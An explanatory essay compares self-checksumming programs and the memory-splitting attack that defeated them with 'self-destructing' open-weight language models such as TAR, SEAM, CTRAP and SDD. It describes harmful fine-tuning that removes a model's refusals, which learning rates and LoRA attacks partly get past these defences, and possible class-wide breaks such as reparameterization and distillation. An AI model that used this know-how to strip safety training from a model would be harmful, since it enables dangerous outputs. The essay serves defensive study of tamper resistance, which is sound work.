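# What self-checking code and self-destructing models assume about the attacker's environment

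## What are self-checking programs and self-destructing models?

Self-checking programs and self-destructing models are two ways of protecting something after its maker has given it to people the maker does not trust. A self-checking program computes checksums over its own instructions while it runs, and misbehaves if someone has changed them. Researchers developed the technique in the 1990s and early 2000s, largely to stop customers from removing copy protection. A self-destructing model is an open-weight AI model (one whose learned numbers anyone can download) that its developer has trained so that retraining it for harmful uses also ruins its general ability. The first paper on the idea appeared in 2022. Both defences have to work on the attacker's own computer, without contacting a server or relying on special hardware.

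### Shipping once, into hostile hands

The usual threat model for protected software, meaning the statement of what an attacker can do, is called the hostile host. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, describe it as a program running on a machine that a malicious and intelligent user controls. Such a user can change any code on the machine, so the program cannot trust the operating system, and against a determined enough user it cannot trust the hardware either. The reverse problem, a trusted machine running a suspect program, looks easier because the machine's owner can confine the program to a sandbox, while a program on a hostile host has no protected place of its own.

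More recent work calls the same adversary the "man at the end". De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, lists debuggers, emulators that imitate a processor in software, and custom operating systems among the attacker's tools. De Sutter says that an attacker with this kind of access can always succeed given enough time, so protection has to aim to make the attack unprofitable. Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, write that many sellers need the protection to last only until they have sold a large number of copies of a new product.

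Developers of open-weight models face much the same problem. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts open release with access through an API, where customers send requests to a model the developer runs, and the developer can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Once the parameters are released, the developer can no longer do either. Meta gave its Llama model only to people who had applied and accepted its terms, but the files appeared on BitTorrent. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter for offensive pictures, which users could remove by deleting a few lines of code.

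A *weight holder* is anyone who has a copy of a model's parameters, whether stolen or lawfully downloaded, and can run, edit or train it without supervision. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out conditions that a defence should meet, assumes that a weight holder can change the model's architecture, its training objective and the way it produces output. The only limit it assumes is that the attacker cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch. The whole defence depends on that limit, because an attacker with enough money to do so would have little use for anyone else's model.

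The defender is also at a disadvantage because it has to move first. A software company or an AI developer can release a better-defended version later, but the old copies stay in circulation. The attacker can also practice the attack repeatedly. The name "self-destructing" is slightly misleading because only one working copy is destroyed. The weight holder can start again from the original file, having lost some computing time.

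### How a program checks itself

A checksum is a number computed from a string of bytes so that changing the bytes will very probably change the number. The simplest kind is a sum. Suppose three instructions are stored in memory as the numbers 12, 40 and 7, which add up to 59. If someone changes the 40 to 41, the sum becomes 60, which reveals the change. A plain sum would miss a second change that cancels the first, which is one reason to use more elaborate functions. A program can compute a checksum of its own instructions because they are numbers in memory, which it can read like any other data.

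Chang and Atallah explain the need for self-checking with a typical crack. A program asks its user for a serial number and compares it with the correct one through a long procedure. It then uses a single conditional branch, an instruction that jumps one way or the other depending on a result, to decide whether to continue. A cracker can defeat the registration scheme without working out a serial number by overwriting that one instruction so that the program always continues.

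Their remedy is to scatter small routines, which they call guards, throughout the program. A checksumming guard adds up a region of code, such as the one containing the vulnerable branch. One sample guard in Chang and Atallah subtracts the expected checksum from the register that the program uses to find its local variables, then adds the actual code back to the register piece by piece. If the code is untouched, the two cancel (−59 + 12 + 40 + 7 = 0). If the code has been altered, the register ends up slightly wrong and the program looks for its variables in the wrong place. The guard contains no yes-or-no test for tampering that a cracker could overwrite.

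Guards can also check each other, so that removing one sets off another. Chang and Atallah show a program with 307 guards, and they added 25 to the compression tool gzip without enlarging the file. *Dynamic Self-Checking Techniques for Improved Tamper Resistance* (Horne, Matheson and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar network of what it calls testers. According to Wurster and colleagues, later parts of a program protected this way may need the checksum results to work normally, and the failure ideally comes long after the check, in code that seems unrelated to it.

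The attacker wants to remove the licence check and still have a complete program that works at normal speed. The defender uses self-checking code to try to prevent this, by making the whole program depend on the few bytes that the attacker wants to change, so that modifying them breaks the program.

### How training changes a model

A neural network's behaviour comes from its *parameters*, also called weights, which are numbers set by training, so there is no licence check to overwrite. Large language models have billions of parameters. Training makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the *loss*, a score for how wrong the model's output is.

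A model with a single parameter, w, is enough to show how gradient descent works. The model multiplies its input by w, which starts at 1. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6, but the model outputs 2. The error is 4, so if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is 8w − 24, which is −16 at w = 1. Because the gradient is negative, raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent subtracts from w the gradient times a chosen number, the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The model now outputs 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

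At a learning rate of 0.3, the same gradient moves w from 1 to 5.8, far past the target, and the loss rises to 31.36. Another step at that rate would raise it further. Steps must be smaller when the *curvature* is higher. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the parameter moves. Here the slope changes by 8 for each unit of w, so any learning rate above 2/8, or 0.25, makes the loss grow. If the curvature were 80, the limit would be 0.025.

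In a real model the gradient has one entry for every parameter, and an *optimizer* is the rule that turns the gradient into a step. The plain rule is the one above. Adam, which is very common, keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Whoever trains the model chooses the optimizer and learning rate, and for a released model that is the weight holder.

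*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the data are prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. The loss increases as the model assigns lower probability to each successive word or word fragment of the wanted response. A fragment with a probability of 2% adds about 3.9 to the loss, and one at 50% adds about 0.7. Repeated gradient steps make the wanted responses more likely.

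A weight holder does not have to adjust every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 in total. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and after training the weight holder can add BA to W to get a model of the original size (as restated in *BaLoRA*, 2026).

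### What a self-destructing model is for

*Harmful fine-tuning* uses this same method. The prompts ask for something dangerous, the wanted responses comply, and the gradient steps move the model away from the refusals its developer trained into it. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 result in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without going through a service.

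The developer of a self-destructing model wants harmful fine-tuning to be a waste of the attacker's effort. Henderson and colleagues, who introduced the term, had the fairly modest goal of making a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that the attacker would do as well to start from scratch. Later work goes further. Wang and colleagues designed a defence called SEAM to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's performance on everything else too, a loss of general ability known as *collapse*. The attacker wants to remove only the refusals and keep a *capable* model, one that can still reason, write fluently and answer chemistry questions, so a model that agrees to every request but produces gibberish is useless to them.

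Self-destructing models resemble self-checking code in that tampering is meant to ruin what the attacker wants to use, but the mechanism is quite different. A guard is a routine that checks the program's bytes when it runs, whereas nothing in a self-destructing model's file detects tampering. Instead, the developer chooses parameter values so that the attacker's own gradient steps should damage the model. This depends on the attacker taking roughly the kind of steps the developer expected, much as a guard depends on the attacker's processor to run it and give it the right bytes to check.

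### Environment assumptions and class-wide breaks

An *environment assumption* is something a defence takes for granted about the machine or procedure the attacker controls. Self-checking code assumes that the bytes a program reads when it inspects itself are the bytes the processor executes. Self-destructing models assume that the attacker will optimize the released parameters roughly as the developer expected. Henderson and colleagues show this assumption in their notation, where the adversary picks from a set of adaptation procedures and the developer, who cannot know that set, trains against a proxy for it.

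An assumption about an attacker's environment is weaker than one about their resources, because the attacker may be able to make it false by reconfiguring something they already own. An attacker who has a model's weights but lacks the money to train a large model from scratch can't get that money just by wanting it.

A *class-wide break* is one technique that defeats every defence resting on the same assumption, so the attacker doesn't need to study each one separately. Schneier's *Class Breaks* (2016) uses its title for a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems, and explains it with locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the picker has to start again with the next lock. But a flaw in the design of an electronic hotel lock may let someone make a card that opens every door, and then share the method with people who have no skill.

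Overwriting the branch in a registration check is lock-picking in this sense. The cracker has to find that branch in that program, and what they learn may not help with the next one. Chang and Atallah designed their guards to make this work as slow as possible. The layout varies at random from one installation to the next, so even someone who knows the general method still has to map each program. This variation gives no protection against an attack that doesn't depend on the layout. Wurster and colleagues found one that uses a modified operating system, so that the guards read a clean copy of the code while the processor runs the altered one. They point out that the attack code need only be written once. De Sutter makes a related complaint that researchers used to rate protections by the effort of building a tool against them, even though anyone can reuse a tool once it is published.

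Attacking each additional model may cost more than attacking each additional program. Copying a program and running it under a modified operating system costs almost nothing. A technique that works on every self-destructing model could still require a lot of computing for each one. If that computing cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch, the defence would remove most of the financial incentive to attack, even though its assumption was false.

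Three approaches might defeat self-destructing models as a class in this way, with little enough effort to be worthwhile. The first is *reparameterization*, which rewrites the parameters so that the model computes the same function but responds differently to training. The second is to change the objective or use an attack that involves no training. The third is *distillation*, which trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first.

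## What did self-checking code assume about memory, and why did one attack defeat every version?

The designers of self-checking code worked hard to stop crackers from finding and removing the checks, but they did nothing to ensure that the checks read the copy of the code that was running, because it seemed obvious that there was only one.

### Networks of checksums

Suppose a guard, G1, checks the licence branch that a cracker wants to overwrite. The cracker has to disable G1 first, so the developer adds G2 to check G1, and G3 to check G2. This only makes the job longer, because nothing checks G3, and the cracker can disable G3, then G2, then G1, and then change the branch. But if G1 also checks G3, every guard is checked by another, and the cracker has to disable all three at the same time. Chang and Atallah call this arrangement a guard cycle. They recommend connecting the guards so that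 a chain of checks leads from each one to every other, which makes the cracker's work grow in proportion to the number of guards.

A cracker can edit as many bytes as they like before restarting the program, so the hard part of changing several guards at once is finding them all. A single missed guard will still break the program. Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015) explain in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software* that overlapping checks likewise require the attacker to detect every routine before disabling them together.

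The testers in Horne and colleagues' design also overlap, so several of them cover each byte. *A generic attack on hashing-based software tamper resistance*, Wurster's 2005 master's thesis, explains how the design avoids storing a telltale expected checksum for each region. The developer places a spare number, called a corrector, inside the region and chooses it so that the checksum always equals the same constant. With a plain sum, instructions adding up to 59 would need a corrector of −59 to make the total zero. A cracker who changed one byte would have to adjust several correctors to match, and each of those lies in regions that other testers cover. Wurster puts the slowdown from most networks of this kind at around 5%.

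Cycles rule out the strongest checksums. If A's checksum covers the value that B expects, and B's covers the value that A expects, the developer needs to find two numbers that each depend on the other. Algebra is enough to find them when the checksum is simple. A cryptographic hash makes this infeasible because it is designed to prevent anyone from working backward from an output to a suitable input. Developers therefore used weaker checksums and relied on the number of guards and the difficulty of finding them.

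David Aucsmith's 1996 design relied on encryption instead. A small module inside the program decrypted and re-encrypted pieces of itself as it ran, and checked a digital signature of the surrounding code. Every installation had a different module, and Wurster quotes Aucsmith as expecting this to make "class attacks very unlikely". That expectation was reasonable if an attacker had to study the module first.

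### The assumption that two reads agree

Wurster and colleagues write the assumption behind all these designs as D(x) = I(x), where x is a memory address, D(x) is what a program gets when it reads that address as data, and I(x) is what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from it. A guard adds up values of D(x), but the processor executes I(x), so if the two differ, the guard is checking something other than the code that runs.

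In a draft from November 2004, Wurster and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, every proposal for self-checksumming relied on the same assumption about memory. They call the assumption implicit because the designs depended on it without stating it.

Wurster blames an outdated picture of the processor. Programmers tend to imagine a stored-program machine, in which instructions and data share one memory and the processor does not distinguish between them. In such a machine, D(x) = I(x) is hardly an assumption, because each address has only one set of contents. By 2005, however, hardware designers had spent years adding features that treat instructions and data differently, mostly for speed. Operating systems usually hid the difference from programs, so people writing ordinary software had no reason to notice it.

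The same assumption seems to underlie one of Chang and Atallah's suggestions for hiding guards, which was to mix data and instructions together. This might confuse a person or an analysis tool examining the file. But as Wurster and colleagues point out, the processor still distinguishes instruction fetches from data reads, regardless of what the address contains.

An attacker needs control of the operating system to make D(x) and I(x) differ. The designers of self-checking code had already assumed that attackers could have this control, and Wurster and colleagues say that their attack requires only the privileges that the hostile-host threat model allows. The main attraction of self-checking was that a program could verify itself without trusting anything outside it. But a program reads memory through mappings that the operating system controls, so the designers were relying on a component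 that they had assumed was untrustworthy.

Attackers could already make the two reads differ by using an emulator, which can easily return one value for an instruction fetch and another for a data read. But an emulator is much slower than a real processor, which made the attack impractical for games and other programs that need speed. The designers could therefore reasonably assume that D(x) would equal I(x) whenever the program was running at full speed.

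### One address, two pages

A program uses *virtual addresses*, which the processor translates into locations in physical memory. The operating system divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages and keeps a page table, which lists the physical page for each virtual page. This lets several programs run at once without coordinating which parts of physical memory they use.

Looking up an address in the page table takes several memory reads, which would be far too slow to do on every memory access. The processor therefore keeps recent translations in a small, fast store called a *translation lookaside buffer*, or TLB. Many processors have separate TLBs for instructions and data, because a short loop may run the same few instructions thousands of times while working through a large amount of data, and in a shared TLB the data translations could push out the ones for the loop.

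Both TLBs normally get their translations from the same page table, so their entries match. But the processor does not compare them, and an operating system can make them hold different translations of the same virtual page.

A toy example shows how this affects a guard. Suppose each page holds 1,000 numbers, so virtual address 5,040 is position 40 on virtual page 5. The program's three instructions from the earlier example, 12, 40 and 7, are at addresses 5,039 to 5,041. The attacker puts an altered copy of the page, with the instruction 40 changed to 41, on physical page 8 and an intact copy on physical page 9. The instruction TLB translates virtual page 5 to physical page 8, while the data TLB translates it to physical page 9.

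| Use of virtual address 5,040 | Physical location | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The processor fetches an instruction, I(5,040) | Page 8, position 40 | 41 |
| A guard reads data, D(5,040) | Page 9, position 40 | 40 |

The guard reads 12, 40 and 7 from page 9. They add up to the expected checksum, 59, so the program continues as normal. But the processor executes 12, 41 and 7 from page 8. Adding a second guard to check the first would not help, because it would also read intact copies. The attacker can therefore leave every guard running, and all of their checks will pass.

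### What the researchers built

Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji built the attack first for the UltraSparc, a processor that Sun used in its workstations. When a translation is missing from a TLB, the UltraSparc signals the operating system to supply it, using different signals for instructions and data. The researchers modified Linux so that when a data translation was missing for an altered page, Linux supplied the address of the neighbouring physical page, which held the original code.

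The change added six machine instructions to the routine that handles missing data translations. They run only when a translation is missing, so later reads of the same page run at full speed. A companion paper, *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), puts the overhead at less than 0.1%.

The researchers tested the attack on a program they had written themselves. Wurster explains that real self-checking software was hard to obtain. The program computed a simple checksum over all its code. The researchers changed which instructions it executed without altering the checksum routine or its expected value, and the program did not detect the change. Among other gaps, the prototype could not handle a program that copied its code to a new region after starting and ran it from there, though Wurster expected that a determined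 attacker could fix this.

On the x86 processors in most personal computers, software could not fill the TLBs directly, so the researchers used segmentation, an older x86 feature that adds a starting address to every memory reference. Instructions and data can have different starting addresses. Operating systems had long made the two equal so that programs saw a single continuous memory, but a modified operating system can make them different and still have memory look continuous to the program. The x86 version was less complete than the UltraSparc one. In acknowledging that they had not implemented every component, van Oorschot and colleagues point to PaX, a Linux security project that already used segments in similar ways for a different purpose.

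Wurster and colleagues at first judged their attack generally impractical on the PowerPC, AMD's 64-bit version of x86 and most ARM chips, because neither method worked on them. The PowerPC feature that looked most useful could intercept instruction fetches but not data reads, so an attack based on it would have been about as slow as an emulator. In a late note added to the same paper, they said they had since found a version that would work on all three.

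The companion paper describes this wider attack. Even where the processor fills its own TLBs, the operating system can mark a page as absent, which makes the processor hand control to the operating system. The operating system can then tell whether the program was fetching an instruction or reading data, and supply a different translation in each case. The two translations can stay different because the processor doesn't check whether a translation already in a TLB still matches the page table. According to van Oorschot and colleagues, this should work on x86, AMD64, PowerPC, UltraSparc, Alpha and ARM processors, but not on MIPS, which Wurster says has no separate TLBs for instructions and data.

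The claim about six processor families is based mainly on the processors' documentation, since the researchers had implemented only the UltraSparc and x86 versions. I would still be surprised if the claim were badly wrong.

The attack requires only that the processor translate addresses separately for instructions and data, and that the operating system control the page table. Both were standard features. The researchers also outlined other methods, such as using processors' performance counters, so blocking one method would not have been enough.

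### Four tests of a class-wide break

An attack counts as a class-wide break only if it needs no knowledge of the particular defence, works on every member of the class, preserves what the attacker values, and uses few resources. Emulation needs no knowledge of the guards and works on all of them, but it isn't a class-wide break because a game that runs at a fraction of its normal speed is of little use to a pirate.

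An attacker who splits memory doesn't need to know how many guards a program has, where they are or how they calculate their checksums. The attacker still has to find the instruction they want to change, but this becomes easier too, because they can change something, run the program and see what happens without the guards detecting the change.

By contrast, Qiu and colleagues' attack, published ten years later, has to be carried out separately on each program. Their tool records the instructions a program executes and traces how values read from its code affect what it does next, which reveals the checksum routines. The tool works on many different designs, but it only provides information about one program's guards, and the attacker still has to use that information to bypass them.

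The evidence that the attack works on every checksum scheme is more an argument than a set of experiments. The researchers did not run it against Chang and Atallah's guards or Horne and colleagues' testers. They didn't really need to, because every checksum scheme takes its input from D(x), and the attacker decides what D(x) returns. Even a more elaborate checksum gives the expected result when it reads unmodified bytes. Aucsmith's design is also vulnerable, since its module reads the rest of the program as data to check the signature. However, van Oorschot and colleagues say that programs that check the intermediate results of their calculations, instead of their code, appear to be immune. Self-modifying code can also detect the split between data reads and instruction fetches, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005).

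On the attacker's own machine, the split barely affects what the program does or how fast it runs. But the altered program depends on the modified operating system. If a pirate gave it to someone with an ordinary computer, both kinds of read would return the altered code and the guards would work again. To get around this, Wurster suggests using the modified operating system to record which instructions read the program's code. The attacker could then try to remove the guards and distribute a version that runs anywhere. That would again require studying each program separately, and a developer could make it harder by disguising how the program uses its checksums.

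The split takes little effort because the same attack code works on every self-checking program that runs on a given operating system and type of processor. For each new program, the attacker copies the original file and edits the part they want to change. Adding guards to a well-connected network used to increase the attacker's work in proportion, but a program with 307 guards now takes no more work to attack with the split than a program with one.

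## What do self-destructing models assume about the attacker?

A self-destructing model never reads its own parameters, so an attacker can't bypass its defense by supplying a clean copy of them. Its developer must instead guess before release how the attacker will train it.

### From blocking one task to simulating attacks

In a technique they called task blocking, Henderson and colleagues looked for parameters from which a model could still learn the tasks its developer intended but could not easily learn a harmful one. Simple adversarial losses, which penalize a model for being useful for the harmful task, did little to make the model harder to adapt to that task later. That isn't very surprising, because a model can be bad at a task and still be only a few gradient steps away from doing it well.

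The attacker cares about the model that results from fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues therefore used meta-learning, which is training that takes later training into account. Meta-learning is usually used to make a model learn new tasks quickly. They used it for the opposite purpose, simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusting the initial parameters to keep the attacker's loss high.

Their models were small BERT-type models, which do not write text. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first trained the model to scramble its internal handling of text about hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking. This is easy to undo, so they then trained it against simulated attacks. In each round, TAR fine-tunes the current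 model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, checks at several points whether the hazardous knowledge is coming back, and uses the results to adjust the parameters the attack started from. TAR also computes a second loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful.

TAR takes the gradient at the attacked parameters and applies it directly to the starting ones, as if the attack had moved the model by a fixed amount. An exact adjustment would account for how a small change to the starting parameters alters all 64 steps that follow, but that takes far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.

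Tamirisa and colleagues also had to decide what should count as a failed attack. When they tried to maximize the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had, the model learned to have an enormous loss for the first few steps of an attack and a low one afterwards, which would only delay an attacker. They got better results by maximizing *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next word fragments. Llama 3 has 128,256 of these fragments, and a model that gives them all equal probability has a loss of about 11.8. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the right fragment.

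Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked their own models in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, scored 31.2% before the attacks and 64.9% after them. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%, even before any attack. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

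One of the 26 attacks combined a phase of training on hazardous text with a phase on harmless text, and it brought the biosecurity score of an earlier version of TAR back up to 58.7%. After the researchers added short attacks of this type to the simulations, the score after the attack fell to 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also shows that the defence had failed against an attack its designers hadn't simulated. The final version was still weaker against some learning rates outside the simulated range and against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which the simulations never used. Outside researchers pointed out that its resistance beyond 500 steps varied with the order of the training examples.

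TAR often caused collapse, although it was not meant to. When an attack failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, the model usually did badly on general questions as well. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's responsibility. They worried more that honest users might ruin their own copies if some hazardous text got into their training data.

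### How SEAM makes harmful training destructive

Wang and colleagues designed SEAM to make a model collapse when an attacker trains it on harmful data. They argue that most earlier methods only delay the attacker, because the gradient from harmful data still leads to a model that gives harmful help, and the attacker can reach it with larger steps or more examples. Under SEAM, the attacker can still follow that gradient, but every step is meant to damage the model's other abilities.

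It does this with two gradients. The harmful gradient, g_a, comes from harmful prompts paired with answers that comply, and the benign gradient, g_b, comes from ordinary instructions paired with good answers. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 examples of each, taking the harmful ones from the BeaverTails dataset and the benign ones from Alpaca. An attacker who wants to reduce the harmful loss moves the parameters against g_a, and someone who wants to improve the model's general ability moves them against g_b.

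SEAM measures how far the two agree by their *cosine similarity*:

cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. SEAM adds the cosine similarity to the loss it minimizes, so training pushes the value towards −1.

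An attacker's step subtracts the learning rate η times g_a from the parameters. For a small step, the benign loss changes by about −η(g_a · g_b), so it goes up if the dot product is negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its harmful loss, g_a, is (3, 4), and the gradient of its benign loss, g_b, is (−4, −3). Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is −24, so their cosine similarity is −0.96. With a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker's step changes the parameters by −0.03 and −0.04. The harmful loss falls by about 0.25, as the attacker wanted, but the benign loss rises by about 0.24. If g_b had been (4, −3), at right angles to g_a, the same step would have left the benign loss roughly unchanged.

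This also explains how ordinary users can still fine-tune the model. In the example, a user who follows g_b lowers the benign loss by about 0.25 and raises the harmful loss by about 0.24, so harmless training pushes the model further from harmful answers.

The cosine term does not guarantee a collapse. It ignores the gradients' lengths, so two gradients can be perfectly opposed even if the benign one is so short that following the harmful one does hardly any damage. It also describes the gradients only at the parameters the developer releases. Both gradients change as soon as the attacker takes a step, and the formula does not ensure that they stay opposed for the next 250 steps, so this has to be tested by experiment.

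Wang and colleagues were concerned that an attack with few steps might finish before it had damaged the model enough. They added an unlearning term, which raises the loss on harmful answers before release. The attacker then needs more steps, each of which should harm the model's general ability. Without a limit, this term could ruin the model during its preparation, so they took its logarithm.

The utility term trains SEAM's model to answer the same harmful prompts with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is a slightly odd way to preserve usefulness, since it involves no ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues say it worked better than training on benign answers because it counteracts the unlearning term and keeps the model's internal treatment of harmful prompts stable.

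The complete loss is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

where L_ul is the unlearning term, L_up the utility term and L_sd the cosine similarity. The weights α and β were 1 and 0.01 in the main experiments.

Minimizing the cosine term requires the curvature, which is how the gradients change as the parameters change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full table of curvatures would have about 49 billion billion entries. SEAM estimates the part it needs by calculating each gradient twice, at the current parameters and at a point very close by, and dividing the difference by the distance. In the earlier example with one parameter, the gradient was 8w − 24. It is −16 at w = 1 and −15.992 at w = 1.001. The difference of 0.008, divided by 0.001, gives the curvature of 8. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate shrinks as the distance shrinks, although rounding errors dominate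 if the distance is too small.

### How SEAM performed in its designers' tests

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, using AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and five learning rates. Their *harmfulness score* is the average rating that an automatic classifier gives the model's answers to harmful prompts. Their *zero-shot score* is the model's average accuracy on four general tests without worked examples. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over 20 runs.

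| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness (%) | Undefended: zero-shot (%) | SEAM: harmfulness (%) | SEAM: zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model becomes harmful and loses almost no capability, which is what an attacker wants. The SEAM model never becomes very harmful. At the two highest learning rates, its zero-shot score falls to about the level of guessing on a four-option test, and its answers are strings of commas, full stops and words such as "to" and "the".

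Two defences seem to be at work in this table. At the lower learning rates, the model mostly keeps working and still refuses, so the attack fails without much of a collapse. The model collapses only at the higher rates. Wang and colleagues helped to separate the two defences by reducing the weight on the cosine term to a hundredth of its usual value. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the harmfulness score was still only 3.3%, so the other two terms can apparently stop a weak attack by themselves. At 0.0001, it jumped to 67.5%, with a zero-shot score of 47.3%, which shows that the opposed gradients stop the strong attack.

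Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score was above 10% and its zero-shot score was above 30%. The second condition excludes models that have collapsed. They tried a wider set of attacks on Llama-2-7B, which varied the learning rate, used up to 10,000 harmful examples, replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent (SGD), or trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the parameters. None of these attacks compromised the model by this measure.

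The LoRA attacks failed because the model kept refusing. In the two basic versions, harmfulness reached 5.1% and 6.4%, while the zero-shot scores stayed close to 48%. Adapting more of the model's layers raised harmfulness to at most 8.6% and lowered the zero-shot scores to about 44–45%. This is a good result for the defender, but the model still worked, so it did not self-destruct.

An attacker may also want a kind of harm that the developer didn't think of. Wang and colleagues tested this by preparing SEAM with seven of the fourteen categories of harm in BeaverTails and attacking it with the other seven. They conclude that the protection carried over, and it clearly did at most learning rates. At the lowest rate, however, the model counts as compromised under their own rule, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a zero-shot score of 49.7%. One attack on each of two newer models also counts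 as successful under that rule. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 17.5% and a zero-shot score of 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B had scores of 12.6% and 35.5%.

I wouldn't make too much of these cases. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and undefended copies of the two newer models scored about 78% under the same attacks. In the test with unfamiliar categories, the undefended Llama-2-7B scored 27.1%, so SEAM still cut its harmfulness by more than half. But the failures suggest that the most promising attacks on SEAM are strong enough to weaken the model's refusals but too weak to trigger its collapse.

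SEAM reduces performance for honest users much less than TAR did. Before any attack, the SEAM model's zero-shot score was 0.8 points below the original model's. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, it scored 94.4% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on school mathematics problems, compared with 18.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model with extensive further training, but its zero-shot score rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to repair the collapsed model, though, because they still have the original file.

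### Two other ways to cause a collapse

SEAM specifies which way the benign loss should move during an attack, but not what the ruined model will be like. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ruined state in advance as a model that gives the same fixed output, such as the word "error", whatever anyone asks it. Its collapse loss is low when a model behaves like this in ordinary conversation.

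The difficulty is to make the model collapse only after an attack. CTRAP minimizes

ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data))

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the harmful loss, and α for the size of a simulated step. The first part keeps the released model safe and helpful. For the second, CTRAP computes the harmful gradient, works out where one step along it would take the parameters, and measures the collapse loss at that point. Minimizing the sum produces a model that works normally where it is but has a broken neighbour in the direction an attacker is likely to take. TAR also simulates an attack and then looks at the result, but it follows the attack for up to 64 steps, whereas CTRAP looks only one step ahead.

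Yi and colleagues were responding to a weakness in defences that try to erase harmful knowledge. In their experiments, two models with such defences resisted at first, but by roughly 400 steps had learned harmful behaviour about as well as an undefended model. The researchers attribute this to the models' general ability to learn, which survives the erasure, and conclude that a defence has to remove that ability. They report that CTRAP outperformed earlier methods on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their account of the collapse is a little confusing, because they say the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning, while their formula implies that it should fall as the model approaches its fixed output.

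CTRAP was designed for a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' behalf. The attacker can only upload data, and the company chooses the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. The defender therefore knows most of what defenders using the other methods have to guess. If someone stole the model's parameters or the company published them, the defender would lose this advantage.

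*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses no simulated attack. They train the model to answer harmful prompts with well-written text on an unrelated subject, so a question about how to kill someone might get instructions for making coffee. Their dataset has 8,000 such pairs, and they use a second model to check that each answer is irrelevant. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes SDD much simpler than the other methods.

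The reasoning is that an attacker has to displace the model's current answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 100%, so if the coffee instructions have a probability of 60% and the attacker raises a harmful answer from 1% to 90%, the coffee instructions can keep at most 10%. An attack on an SDD model therefore suppresses good writing, rather than the refusals that an ordinary model doesn't need to write well. Chen and colleagues expect this to make the model's writing worse in general.

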